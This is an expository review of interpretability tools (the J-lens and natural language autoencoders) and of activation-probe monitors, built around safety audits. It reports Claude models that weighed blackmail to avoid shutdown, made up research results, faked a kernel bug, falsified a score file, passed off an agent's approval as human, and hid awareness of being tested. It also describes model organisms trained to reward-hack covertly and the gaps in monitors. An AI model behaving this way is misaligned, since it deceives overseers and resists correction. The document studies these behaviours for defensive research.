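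The model named the J-space part 80% of the time and never named the other part. A typical reply denied that there was any hidden thought. The NLA named both parts every time. In twelve further trials, Viswanath combined the J-space part of one concept with the other part of a different one. The model named the J-space concept in three of these trials and no concept in the other nine, while the NLA named both concepts in all twelve. When he injected nothing or a random direction, the NLA reported no concept.

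These figures depend on where Viswanath drew the boundary. He began with the 200 strongest directions and six concepts, measured the probability that the model would answer "yes", and got results that looked as he had hoped. The results reversed when he used sixteen concepts. The model never named the J-space part, but it named the part supposedly outside the J-space about half the time. He also found that random directions made the model more likely to say "yes" than real concepts did, so he switched to counting correctly named concepts. After trying a range of cut-offs, he chose 2,000 directions because that gave the clearest separation.

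He chose the cut-off for its result, so the contrast between 80% and zero is weak evidence of where a boundary lies in the model. His J-space part also differs from the one in Anthropic's experiments, which used a small set of word vectors. Llama-3.3-70B's activations have 8,192 dimensions, so a random vector would have about 24% of its squared length along any 2,000 of them. The concept vectors had about 30%, only slightly more.

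When Viswanath injected the part that the model never named into neutral text, the concept's word typically became at least several hundred thousand times as likely, starting from a very low probability. He takes this to mean that hidden content was influencing the model. The result also raises doubts about the split, because the J-lens should find exactly the directions that make a word more likely. Some of the "hidden" part may have been J-space content that fell below the cut-off.

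The NLA result is more secure because it shows that another tool can identify content that a model does not report. But Viswanath acknowledges that he tested only injected concepts and that natural activations are the next step. In a preliminary test on line lengths, the NLA's output never included the exact character count that the J-lens shows. Its output also sometimes contained made-up details, such as a reference to the "Batman franchise". Content may still be present when either tool fails to show it.

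### Concepts without a single token

Some content may be missing from the readout only because the J-lens has no vectors for words that span several tokens. For "blackmail" and "photosynthesis", it shows only "black" and "phot". A phrase such as "prompt injection" appears as two separate words that the reader has to connect.

Gurnee and colleagues built a template lens to test whether they could recover longer words. For each of about 12,700 common words, Claude wrote short passages that stop just before the word would appear. The researchers averaged the activations at the ends of these passages and adjusted the result to isolate what distinguishes that word from the others. On questions with an unspoken intermediate concept, the J-lens did much worse as the concept grew from one token to four. The template lens did about equally well at all lengths, both at showing the concept and at changing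 the answer when the concept was swapped.

Besides sometimes jumping ahead to the answer, the template lens has the drawback that researchers have to choose its vocabulary in advance.

*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) avoids a fixed vocabulary. Its method, Concept Lens, takes the words the J-lens lists and has the model complete them into phrases, using the original prompt as context. In one example, the model had to infer "black hole" before answering "event horizon", and the J-lens listed "black". Concept Lens then derives a vector for each candidate phrase from the model's activations and compares it with the activation under study.

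In tests of five open models on 2,400 prompts with an unspoken phrase, the method put the right phrase among the top ten in 36.6% of cases on average, compared with 21.7% for the template lens. When Gong and colleagues added the right phrase to the candidates themselves, the rate rose to at least 80% in every model. The method therefore fails mostly because the right phrase is missing from its candidates, and much less often because the activation doesn't match the phrase. Swapping the derived vectors also moved the models' answers in the expected direction.

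The vocabulary limit therefore comes largely from the tool. A better tool may not remove it completely, because some concepts have no natural short phrase. In the calculation above, the J-lens showed "doubled" for multiplying by two, but there is no comparable word for adding seven.

### Who did what to whom

A ranked list of words can't show binding, the link between each participant and its role. For example, "doctor, nurse, treat" doesn't show who treated whom. Gurnee and colleagues left open whether the J-space contains this information in some other form.

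In *A Bag of Concepts*, Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) looked for information about who acts on whom in Qwen3.6-27B and two sizes of Gemma 3. They wrote sentences in which the same person was sometimes the one acting and sometimes the one acted on, and varied word order and grammar separately so that neither revealed the role. A linear probe on the full activation identified the role almost perfectly, but a linear probe on the J-space component did worse than one on a random subspace of the same size. They also used more flexible probes to try to catch bindings that a linear probe would miss.

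This shows that the models represent roles and that a linear probe can find them, but not in the small J-space component. For these models, the word list alone doesn't seem to explain why the roles are missing there. The extraction could still be partly responsible, because it keeps only a few vectors and might discard a weak signal about roles.

Results from an ablation test were less uniform across models. Dawlah and colleagues removed the ten most active lens directions at one layer and compared the damage to performance on questions about roles and questions about which participant matched a description. Performance on role questions fell more in the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, but they found no such extra damage in the other two models. The J-space may therefore contribute to binding in some models even though the roles are not readable there. The 27-billion-parameter model was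 both larger than the other Gemma model and tuned to follow instructions, so the comparison doesn't show whether size or tuning explains the difference.

### Silent layers and unreadable positions

The J-lens shows mostly noise in roughly the first third of Claude's layers, and either the lens or the model could be responsible.

*R-lens* (Blank et al., 2026) provides evidence of a gap in the J-lens itself. When researchers fit a J-lens, errors can build up on the way back from the end of the network to the early layers. The paper's R-lens limits these errors by treating some quantities, such as the normalisation scale, as constants during the backward computation, and is otherwise the same as the J-lens.

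In the prompt "The capital of the country where sushi originated is", the R-lens shows "Japan" at the word "sushi" at layer 2, while the J-lens shows it there only at layer 14. At the misspelling "aganst", the R-lens ranks "against" first at layer 4, and the J-lens never shows it at that position. In another example, at the word "Verona", the R-lens ranks "Italy" first around layer 5, while the J-lens ranks it below 1,000th. The R-lens's advantage is absent in the smallest models tested and grows with model size.

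Blank and colleagues tested whether these early representations matter by removing them on 30 two-step questions. In nearly all models, this lowered accuracy much more than removing the corresponding J-lens directions did. The two smaller mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, were exceptions when the researchers restricted the ablation to the first half of the layers.

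The J-lens's poor readings in early layers are therefore at least partly a limitation of the tool. But a concept can be readable without being in a workspace, because many parts of the network must also be able to use it. The experiment with blended country names, which did not depend on the J-lens, also pointed to a change at about layer 38. The model's workspace could still start there, even if a better lens can read words in earlier layers.

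The J-lens also gives lists that look meaningless at some positions in the middle layers. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether these lists come from noise in the averaging, concepts without a single token, or real content that they fail to recognise, and they haven't measured how often the lists occur. Noise explains some of them, since Yan and colleagues recovered more intermediate concepts by leaving out the weaker pairs of positions. Nobody has shown how many would remain with a perfect tool.

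### What lets content in?

The line-length experiment shows that a question can bring a number into the J-space, but not how it does so. Questions can also bring in other properties of a text. When Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude to predict the next word of a passage in British spelling, it continued with "colour", but the name of the dialect hardly appeared in the readout. The name did appear at several positions in the same passage when they asked which dialect the author used.

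Instructions have a similar but less predictable effect. Just mentioning a concept put it in the J-space almost as often as telling the model to focus on it. Telling the model not to think about the concept made little difference, but calling it irrelevant to the task reduced its presence considerably.

The researchers suggest that the model uses the J-space when it has to pass an intermediate result to whatever operation the prompt requires, but not for routine processing. This fits the experiments with languages and line lengths, but in those tasks the difference between the two was clear from the start. For an unfamiliar task, the researchers can't predict whether the model will use the J-space.

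A more accurate lens would not fill this gap by itself. In *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, Nanda points out that the J-lens shows the variables a model stores but reveals little about how the model computes them. The network's weights provide some evidence about that computation, because MLP neurons tend to read from the J-space most strongly in the early workspace layers and write to it most strongly in the later ones. To explain what enters the J-space, researchers would have to trace a number such as the line length from the part of the activation where the model uses it without stating it to the J-space, and find the components that move it only when the prompt includes a request for it.

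## What has reading internal states revealed in safety audits?

Before Anthropic releases a model, researchers and other AI models put it in situations where it might misbehave, then study the transcripts. A transcript shows what the model wrote, but often not whether it suspected a test, or whether a false statement was a mistake or a lie. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* applies the J-lens to six audit cases to look for assessments the model did not write down.

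### Six cases from audits of Claude

In the first case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 works as an email assistant. It learns from the emails that an executive is having an affair and will have the assistant shut down later that day. Gurnee and colleagues read the J-lens at selected positions in the emails, before the model had written anything. At the emails about the affair, the readout included "leverage", "scandal" and "black", the first part of "blackmail". At the shutdown announcement, it included "threat", "survival" and "preservation". Just before the model's turn to write, it included "leverage", "threatening", "murder" and "solution".

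"Fake" and "fictional" also appeared early in the prompt, so the model apparently recognised that the scenario was artificial. In 71% of 180 runs, it later wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was a test. It did not attempt blackmail in any of the 180 runs, and did so only after the researchers removed the test-related words from its J-space. "Leverage" and "threatening" may therefore mean that the model considered blackmail, or only that it understood that the emails made blackmail possible, but they don't show that it had decided on it.

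In the second case, an auditing model told Claude Opus 4.5 to search for whatever it was curious about. Opus looked up recent interpretability research, and the auditor returned fake search results claiming that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team and deployed unsafe models. Opus did not mention these results and instead reported made-up research progress. As Opus processed the search results, the J-lens readout included "fake", "injection", "false", "prompt", "fraud" and "poison". Opus seems to have taken the results for a prompt injection, an attack that hides manipulative content in material a model reads. When the user asked whether it had seen the results, the readout at the question mark contained "transparency", "honest" and "disclosure".

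Here the readout provides an explanation that is hard to get from the transcript. Nanda writes in his review that he would not have thought of it on a first reading. But the explanation is incomplete, because recognising an attack doesn't explain why Opus invented progress instead of saying it distrusted the results. Gurnee and colleagues say the recognition led Opus to leave the results out, but they describe no intervention that tests this.

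The other four cases come from the audit of Claude Opus 4.6. In one, Opus tried to find a bug in an operating-system kernel, failed, and decided to insert one itself and present it as a discovery. "Panic" appeared at the comma where it changed course, and "fake" appeared at the verb "add", before Opus wrote any word related to deception. "Fake" then stayed prominent while Opus went back and forth between the fabrication and one more honest attempt.

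In another case, Opus was supposed to improve a system's performance score but instead edited the file that recorded the score. "Manipulation" appeared as it typed the false values, and "realistic" appeared in the sentence where it decided to make the edit. Anthropic thinks "realistic" likely reflects an intention to make the numbers look plausible.

In the third Opus 4.6 case, a tool returned a wrong value and Opus silently replaced it with the correct one. "Secret" appeared right after the wrong value. "Hiding" had appeared before the tool returned anything. The researchers attribute this to the system prompt, which described tool calls as private. In the last case, Opus had a subordinate agent approve an action and then treated the approval as if a human had given it. "Fake" and "fraud" appeared as it wrote the message.

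In all four cases, a careful reader of the full transcript could see what Opus had done. The readouts are useful mainly as evidence about whether it acted knowingly. If Opus had edited the score file by mistake, it would be surprising to find the word "manipulation" in the readout.

### Two models with planted flaws

Nobody knows for certain what a production model's internal states represent, so audits of production models can't show whether a readout of those states is correct. Model organisms help because researchers deliberately train a flaw into them and so know what a correct readout should find.

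Other Anthropic researchers had made a model that cheats on coding tasks. They first trained it on synthetic documents about ways to cheat, then used reinforcement learning on coding tasks, where it learned to cheat often and became misaligned in other ways. Later safety training made it behave well in chat, but it stayed misaligned when working as a coding agent.

Gurnee and colleagues compared a clean baseline with the model after each of these three stages, using 40 ordinary coding prompts. Half asked for a function for the user's own system, and half showed a test that the code had to pass. At the start of each reply, they counted how often words such as "fake", "trick", "fraud", "secretly" and "hidden" were among the top ten in the workspace layers. When they forced the reply to begin with "I", these words were common in all three altered versions and almost absent in the baseline. For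 a prompt requesting a program that checks credit-card numbers, the baseline's list contained "code" and "request", while deception words dominated the lists of the altered versions.

Anthropic describes this as a malicious goal that was visible even when the model wasn't acting on it. The comparison between stages calls for more caution, because the words were already common after the synthetic documents alone, before the model had practised cheating, so they could partly reflect a topic that came up often in those documents. They became more frequent after the coding stage and less frequent after safety training, which fits a disposition better than a familiar topic. They were also weaker over the first 20 tokens that the model generated itself, and absent on prompts that did not involve code. Nanda is not particularly impressed, because he suspects that this kind of misalignment is easy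 to detect.

The second model organism believes that reward models, the automated graders used in training, share certain biases, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. It exploits these biases and hides this. Gurnee and colleagues looked for "reward" and "bias" among the top 25 words at the start of its replies. The prompts included neutral questions ("What is 17 times 23?"), requests that trigger a bias, such as one for a banana bread recipe, and questions about the model itself. Both words appeared consistently with all three kinds of prompt, and never in a baseline model without the hidden objective.

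The logit lens showed neither word at the same positions in the same model. The difference between the lenses isn't always so large. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) reports suppressed words on 25 prompts with the J-lens and on 21 with the logit lens, between 61% and 94% of the depth of the open model Minerva-7B.

Nanda is much more impressed by this organism because finding its objective had taken many researchers a while. He adds that such training may make a model think about its narrow subject all the time, so a goal that arose in normal training could be harder to see. The researchers also knew to count the words "reward" and "bias". An auditor who didn't know this would have had to notice them in a list made up mostly of words like "ai", "chat" and "assistant".

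### Descriptions in whole sentences

In May 2026, two months before the J-lens paper, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced the natural language autoencoder (NLA). Viswanath later used this method on Llama-3.3-70B. An NLA consists of two language models that start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation in place of one token's input vector and writes a description. The reconstructor, which has only the layers up to the one under study, tries to rebuild the activation from that description. Training minimises the reconstruction error ‖h − rebuilt h‖², as in a sparse autoencoder but without the penalty for using many directions. The researchers report reconstruction quality as the share of variance explained, which is 0 if the reconstructor always gives the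 average activation and 1 if it is perfect.

Without initial training, the verbalizer produces nonsense because it has never received an activation as input. The researchers therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read text snippets and write what a language model would probably be thinking about at the end of each. They trained the verbalizer to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the summaries. After this training, the reconstructions typically explained 30% to 40% of the variance in the activations.

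Reinforcement learning then rewarded the verbalizer for descriptions that let the reconstructor rebuild the activation accurately, while the reconstructor learned to work with the new descriptions. The finished NLAs explained 60% to 80% of the variance. This objective doesn't require descriptions to be true or even readable. They stay readable because of the first stage and a penalty for drifting too far from that stage.

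NLAs have helped researchers find faulty training data. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one transcript, the NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian long before the model wrote any, as if the model had taken the user for a Russian speaker. This led the researchers to search the training data, where they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the reply in the original language.

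In another case, a rigged calculator returned 492 when the correct answer was 491. Opus reported 491 without mentioning the difference. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before using the tool, and a separate analysis of which features influenced the answer supported this. References to deception appeared only at the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore think the model registered the discrepancy and had not planned to deceive anyone.

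Researchers have since used NLAs in other audits. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, mention an early version of Claude Mythos Preview that exploited a flaw to gain extra system privileges and then removed the evidence. The NLA described the removal as an attempt to avoid detection. In their own tests, they gave the open model Qwen3-8B clerical tasks with a broken tool and kept the cases where it made up a result without saying so. Some descriptions of the made-up text contained phrases such as "mock license records". The results varied so much between training runs that they did not use this test to compare NLAs.

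NLAs also helped auditing agents investigate the organism that exploits reward-model biases. With an NLA and chat access, agents could identify the cause of the organism's behaviour without access to its training data, while sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. However, the NLA started as a copy of the organism, so its descriptions could draw on knowledge of the planted biases already in its weights, even if the activation did not contain that knowledge. This weakens the result as evidence about the activation, though it may not matter to an auditor who only needs a lead. The descriptions also depended on the layer, and those from NLAs trained two-thirds of the way through the network often mentioned individual biases but never reward models.

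### Hidden awareness of being tested

If a model behaves well because it suspects it is being tested, its behaviour in the test is weak evidence of how it will behave in use. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for such unspoken suspicions in Opus 4.6. They applied the NLA to 50 random tokens from the model's replies in each transcript, and flagged the transcript if any of the 50 descriptions treated the situation as a test. Another model classified the descriptions, and its labels agreed with those of two of the researchers on 97% of the 186 descriptions graded by hand.

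The method flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of these, the model never mentioned a test in its output. In one run of the blackmail scenario, Opus declined without saying that it suspected a test, but a description read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

The researchers could not observe what the model believed, so they tested whether the measure changed as expected. It rose when they steered the model toward its representation of being tested, and fell when they steered it away. When they rewrote the prompts in eleven evaluations to resemble real use, the measure fell or stayed the same on every one. Among 50 transcripts of Anthropic employees using Claude Code, a coding tool, the method flagged two, both of them conversations about designing evaluations.

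This supports using the measure to compare evaluations, but the percentages can't be read as the model's estimate of whether it is in a test. They depend on how many tokens the researchers sample. Across the whole blackmail evaluation, the NLA flagged fewer transcripts than an ordinary reading of the text did, because few of the sampled tokens came from the passage in which the model mentioned the test. Even the descriptions of tokens right next to such a passage contained no sign of suspicion.

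### Why a fluent description may be false

NLA descriptions often contain false details. For a text about Korean history, one description named a chronicle the text did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about a text's general theme are more often correct than specific ones, and that statements are more likely to be true if they recur at several tokens. Deleting a true statement harms the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference is too noisy to show whether a particular statement is true.

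Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that accurate reconstruction shows only that a description contains enough information to identify the activation. A visitor can find a house described as "the one with the red door" even if the door is orange. Similarly, a reconstructor may recover the right activation from a description that is wrong about what the model is doing.

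Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested a publicly released NLA by using its reconstructor to judge which of several descriptions best matched an activation. The NLA's own description matched better than descriptions of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. When Denamganaï changed a single claim in the description to mention something absent from the conversation, the original matched better only 60.2% of the time, with a standard error of 6.7 points over 35 comparisons, which is not clearly better than guessing.

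The test is small and assumes that the NLA's own descriptions are true, but the reconstructor could compare each description with the real activation, which a human reader can't do. Denamganaï tested only facts that anyone can check in the conversation, so the result doesn't show how well NLAs describe a model's plans or beliefs.

More training does not reliably reduce false claims in the descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during reinforcement learning. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) found that the rate grew in three families of open models, even as the descriptions became more useful. The results could differ because the groups studied different models or because they measured false claims differently. Bazzani and Mossing found that with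 longer training, some descriptions became less useful for auditing even though the reconstruction kept improving. For example, the descriptions mentioned the method behind a mathematical answer less often.

Bazzani and Mossing reduced false claims by having a language model reward true statements and penalise false ones in a short final stage of training. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports less success with a reward for grounded statements, which raised the score only by changing which sentences the metric counted. Both methods can check statements about the text, but no comparable check exists for a statement such as "the model intends to mislead the grader".

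It is also unclear how much activation-reading tools reveal beyond what is in the transcript. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), agents read a transcript and predicted whether a specified change to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. Some agents could also use an NLA, sparse-autoencoder features or an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about activations. Bazzani and Mossing report that agents with these tools predicted no better than agents with the transcript alone. Predicting behaviour under a changed prompt is only one use of the tools, and the activations may not contain the relevant information. But audits of why a model did something often depend on this kind of prediction.

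### The J-lens and NLAs compared

| | J-lens | NLA |
|---|---|---|
| Making the tool | Averages derivatives over a small set of prompts | Trains two language models; reinforcement learning for Gemma-3-27B took 1.5 days on 16 data-centre GPUs |
| Reading one activation | One matrix multiplication per layer | Generates about 500 tokens |
| Readout | Ranked list of single tokens | Sentences that can describe relations and plans |
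| Typical problem | Words whose meaning in context is unclear | Plausible claims that the activation may not support |

The J-lens takes less compute than an NLA, so an auditor can apply it to every token of a long transcript, while Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider an NLA impractical beyond about ten thousand tokens. The J-lens is also better grounded, because a fixed calculation produces its list from the activation, whereas an NLA's verbalizer is a language model and could infer things that the activation does not contain.

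Gurnee and colleagues compared the tools in an automated audit. An investigator, itself a copy of Opus 4.6, received six transcripts and 18 claims about what the model had been thinking, and could request readouts at any token. A judge gave each answer up to ten points, half for correctness and half for the evidence. The investigator did about as well with the J-lens as with an NLA on four of the six transcripts, and somewhat better overall with the J-lens than with a sparse autoencoder. Gurnee and colleagues did not test an investigator without a readout tool, so the comparison doesn't show how many points the investigator could have earned from the transcripts alone.

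The J-lens did much worse on the other two transcripts. On the one with the Russian reply to an English prompt, it scored 6.0 and the NLA scored 9.9. The J-lens showed nothing specifically Russian before the word "vodka", the first obvious Russian cue in the prompt, so the investigator rejected the claim that the model had already identified the user as Russian. In the other transcript, the user asked for an odd number, but the model gave an even one because the system prompt described a reward for even numbers. The J-lens showed "reward", "contestant" and "rejection". The investigator called this evidence "suggestive but far from conclusive", and the J-lens scored 4.5, compared with 10.0 for the NLA.

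These scores are hard to interpret because the answers treated as correct came from the earlier NLA study. Nanda finds the comparison encouraging because the J-lens requires far fewer resources, but he doesn't completely trust the NLA's answers. If the NLA was wrong about a transcript, an investigator using the J-lens could have a correct answer marked wrong. In the Russian case, some independent evidence supports the NLA: the model still answered in Russian when researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". This shows that the model didn't need that word, but not that it had identified the user as Russian from the start of the prompt.

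### What does "fake" refer to?

The word "fake" appeared in the readouts for the blackmail scenario, the prompt injection and the search for a kernel bug. It probably referred to the whole situation in the first, the search results in the second and the model's own plan in the third. The readout lists words without showing what each one applies to, so the researchers worked this out from the surrounding text.

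"Fictional" is just as ambiguous. When Sonnet 4.5 played one of 40 characters, "fictional" and "disclaimer" often ranked high at the start of its turn, but they did not when the system prompt identified it as Claude. In a role-play, "fictional" presumably means that the model is speaking as somebody else, and a request for a role-play does not indicate a test.

A word that seems to express an attitude may also have no visible effect on behaviour. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between two options, then started its answer with the one it had not preferred. "BUT" became prominent in the readout, much more so than when they started the answer with the preferred option. The model still argued for the less preferred option in 88% of cases, so an auditor who took "BUT" to mean the model would object would usually have been wrong.

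Matched prompts can rule out some interpretations of a word in a readout. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) counts words related to falsity in the J-lens readout and compares the count with a baseline that has no inserted fact. In the original model, a false fact raised the count well above this baseline, so the subject matter alone doesn't explain the words. To distinguish "this statement is false" from "I am about to write something false", researchers would need further comparisons, such as a version of the kernel task in which someone else had planted the fake bug. If "fake" appeared equally often in both versions, it would be weak evidence of the model's own intentions.

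### Selection and false alarms

Gurnee and colleagues do not say how many transcripts they examined before choosing the six audit cases, or how often "fake", "panic" and "manipulation" appear in similar transcripts where nothing went wrong. They also chose the positions at which they read the J-lens. A J-lens readout contains many words across many layers and tokens, so a researcher who already knows about the misconduct can probably find some that fit. The cases show that relevant words can appear, but not how often they are misleading. Nanda suspects that a monitor for hidden deception based on such words would raise many false alarms.

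The appendix to the J-lens paper defines a score for evaluation awareness as the average log-probability that the lens gives to "fictional" and "simulation", minus the average for a hundred unrelated words such as "recipe" and "guitar". The paper checks this score against an NLA at about 94,000 positions where Opus 4.6 began a turn. The NLA had flagged 198 of these as showing unspoken awareness of a test.

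A randomly chosen flagged position scored higher than a randomly chosen unflagged one 85% of the time (a measure called the AUC), compared with 50% for guessing. This is good for such a simple score, but flagged positions are so rare that most alarms would still be false. A threshold exceeded by 5% of unflagged positions would raise about 4,700 false alarms and at most 198 correct ones.

"Correct" here means only that the J-lens agrees with the NLA. Nanda isn't fully convinced that NLAs detect evaluation awareness well, and he expects the two tools to agree partly because both rely on the structure of the model's embedding space. He thinks their agreement supports each of them somewhat. In a separate comparison with real use, 12 of 16 evaluations had a higher score than Claude Code sessions, and 10 had a higher score than Claude.ai conversations. For the other six, the score would not have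 distinguished the evaluation from ordinary conversation.

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* provides a test that does not depend on NLAs. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it judged that a prompt was a test, and not to mention the test in its reasoning. They then used activations from just before the model began to reason to predict whether the sign would appear. Anthropic's two-word score had a median AUC of 53% over four sets of prompts, barely better than guessing. The best of 22 J-lens scores, which used a longer list of words, reached 72%, compared with 66% for the best trained classifier and 63% for activation oracles. On one of the four sets, the best J-lens score was also close to chance.

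The 72% figure is somewhat optimistic because it is the best of 22 scores, chosen after the fact. Other features of the test may have made the J-lens look worse than it is. The model may sometimes not recognise a test until it has begun to reason, and a readout taken earlier would miss this. The model also responds mainly to prompts that look like exam questions and much less to suspicious requests, so "fictional" and "simulation" may be the wrong words for what it detects.

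## Can internal readouts serve as continuous monitors in deployed systems?

In an audit, a researcher can spend an hour on one transcript and work out what the word "fake" refers to. A monitor in a deployed system has to classify every conversation, often while the model is still answering, and nearly all of those conversations are harmless. So far, AI companies have described supervised probes for this purpose, not the J-lens, and they train each probe to detect one chosen kind of content.

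### From a probe to an alarm

Developers train the probe on conversations that people or other models have labelled as harmful or harmless, often using activations from a single middle layer. Training sets a list of weights w and a constant b, which give each token a score:

score at token t = w·h_t + b

A conversation contains many tokens, so the monitor has to pool their scores into a single number, for example by taking the average or the highest score. The developers then use a separate set of labelled conversations to choose a threshold. If a new conversation scores above the threshold, the system can block the answer or pass the conversation to a larger language model to check.

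The main attraction of monitoring with internal readouts is their low cost, because the model already computes its activations to answer and a simple probe adds very little work per token. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) note in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that having a comparably capable language model read every conversation could double the cost of running the service.

### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

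Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind built probes to detect when users ask Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. This is difficult because a student asking how a famous breach worked uses much the same vocabulary as an attacker. The test data therefore included many harmless questions about security. It also included very long prompts, made by adding the code of whole software projects to a short request. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

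Storing activations for long prompts takes a lot of space, so the researchers trained most of their probes on short ones. A linear probe that averages the token scores missed 13.7% of attacks in short prompts and 99.1% in long ones, because the ordinary tokens in a long prompt far outnumber the attack tokens. Suppose an attack takes up 100 tokens that each score 10, and the other 899,900 tokens each score −1. The average is −0.999, almost the same as for a prompt without an attack.

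An attention probe learns which tokens to weight most heavily in the average. It still missed 87.9% of the long attacks, because there were so many ordinary tokens that even a small weight on each diluted the signal.

Taking the highest score instead of the average solves the dilution problem but can cause more false alarms on long prompts. The researchers' MultiMax probe has several sets of weights, finds the highest-scoring token for each set, and adds up these scores. One version missed 0.4% of the long attacks but raised false alarms on 7.8% of the harmless long prompts, and a version with more sets of weights raised them on 82%. A longer prompt gives the probe more chances to raise a false alarm. If each harmless token had a one-in-a-million chance of triggering one, independently of the others, a prompt of 900,000 tokens would have a 59% chance of triggering at least one.

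The researchers selected a compromise design for further tests. It computes a weighted average within every window of ten neighbouring tokens and takes the highest of these averages, so a single odd token has less influence and a short attack still stands out. AlphaEvolve, a Google system that uses language models to write and improve programs, found another design that did about as well.

| Classifier | Attacks missed in long prompts | False alarms on long prompts | Weighted error over all tests |
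|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average score | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| MultiMax probe | 0.4% | 7.8% | 5.35% |
| Windowed attention probe (selected) | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.64% |
| AlphaEvolve's probe | 4.8% | 1.7% | 2.53% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite reading the prompt | 55.4% | 0.2% | 3.71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the prompt | 6.1% | 0.7% | 2.04% |

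Training on long prompts also worked, but it took 22 times the resources. The new designs achieved most of the benefit when trained on short prompts alone.

The weighted error in the last column counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because attacks are rare and the company wants to avoid blocking ordinary users. It therefore differs from the share of prompts that a classifier gets wrong, and it can be low even when a classifier misses many attacks. The selected probe has a weighted error of 2.64%, yet it missed 26% of attacks that built up over several turns of conversation, about twice as many as Gemini 2.5 Flash did.

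The researchers then combined the probe with a language model in a cascade with two thresholds. The system treats a prompt as harmless if the probe's score is below the lower threshold and as an attack if the score is above the upper one. Only the prompts in between go to the language model. Sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone, presumably because the two make different mistakes. A cascade could also have a lower error than Flash at roughly one-fiftieth of its cost. The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so the saving is better established than the gain in accuracy. Attackers who adapt their prompts to a defence can still often get past both probes and language-model classifiers.

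Google has since deployed probes based on this work in versions of Gemini that the public uses.

### Where the labels come from

A supervised probe depends on its labelled examples, and real examples of serious misuse are scarce. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), McKenzie and colleagues used artificial ones. They trained probes on synthetic conversations to recognise high-stakes situations, in which a mistake by the model could seriously harm the user. On real-world datasets unlike the training data, the probes reached an average AUC above 91%, about as good as medium-sized language models that either followed a prompt or had extra training for the task. (Guessing would give 50%.)

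The change of dataset makes it less likely that the probes had learned only the style of the synthetic text, as Devbunova's probe had learned the format of benchmark questions. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that similar probes could detect situations that are high-stakes for the AI itself, such as attempts at scheming. That would be harder to test. A reader can usually tell whether a conversation concerns somebody's health or savings, but nobody has a large collection of conversations in which a model is known to have schemed.

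A larger classifier can also supply the labels. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which describes Anthropic's defences against jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training), trained a linear probe on activations from all layers of Claude Sonnet 4. A classifier that Anthropic had built from the same model labelled the training conversations with probabilities instead of yes or no. Using more than a quarter of the available data did not help. The researchers set the probe and several separate classifiers to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot use. At that setting, the probe was nearly as robust to attacks as classifiers built from small language models, and combining the two kinds improved robustness and lowered costs. However, the probe may also learn the larger classifier's mistakes.

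Tillman and Mossing (2025), two OpenAI researchers, looked for ways to make better use of a small number of labels in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*. They compared several kinds of probe on a version of ChatGPT-4o. The tasks were detecting harassment and violence, spotting wrong answers to factual questions, and telling positive film reviews from negative ones.

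In prompted probing, the model processes the text again with a question added, such as whether the passage contains violence. The probe uses the activation at the last token, just before the model would answer. The question presumably makes the model gather the relevant information at that position. This method needed fewer labelled examples than ordinary probing and generalized well to new kinds of text, so Tillman and Mossing recommend it wherever the extra pass is practical. The model's own yes-or-no answer was a reasonable alternative that needs no labels, but the probes did substantially better with enough training data.

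Tillman and Mossing recommend probes on sparse-autoencoder features when a second reading of the text would take too much compute. They took the highest value of each of about 512,000 features across the text, then kept the thousand or so features that differed most between the two classes. Probes on these features did better than probes on raw activations. This is one of the few cases where partial understanding of a model directly improves a monitor. The gain is not dependable, though, because earlier comparisons they cite found little or no benefit from such features unless the probe used the highest value across tokens.

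### Activation classifiers at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI introduced what it calls activation classifiers for the two larger models in its GPT-5.6 family. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), these classifiers monitor the model's activations while it writes. If the activations suggest that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the text on the user's screen while a separate check reviews the content, then either blocks the answer or lets it continue. OpenAI reserves this for higher-risk uses.

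The company also uses activation classifiers to help pick out conversations that touch on dangerous biology or cybersecurity. A second model then reasons about whether the answer breaks the rules. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes the same arrangement for the more capable GPT-6 Astra. Activation patterns differ between models, so OpenAI has to retrain and retune the classifiers for each one.

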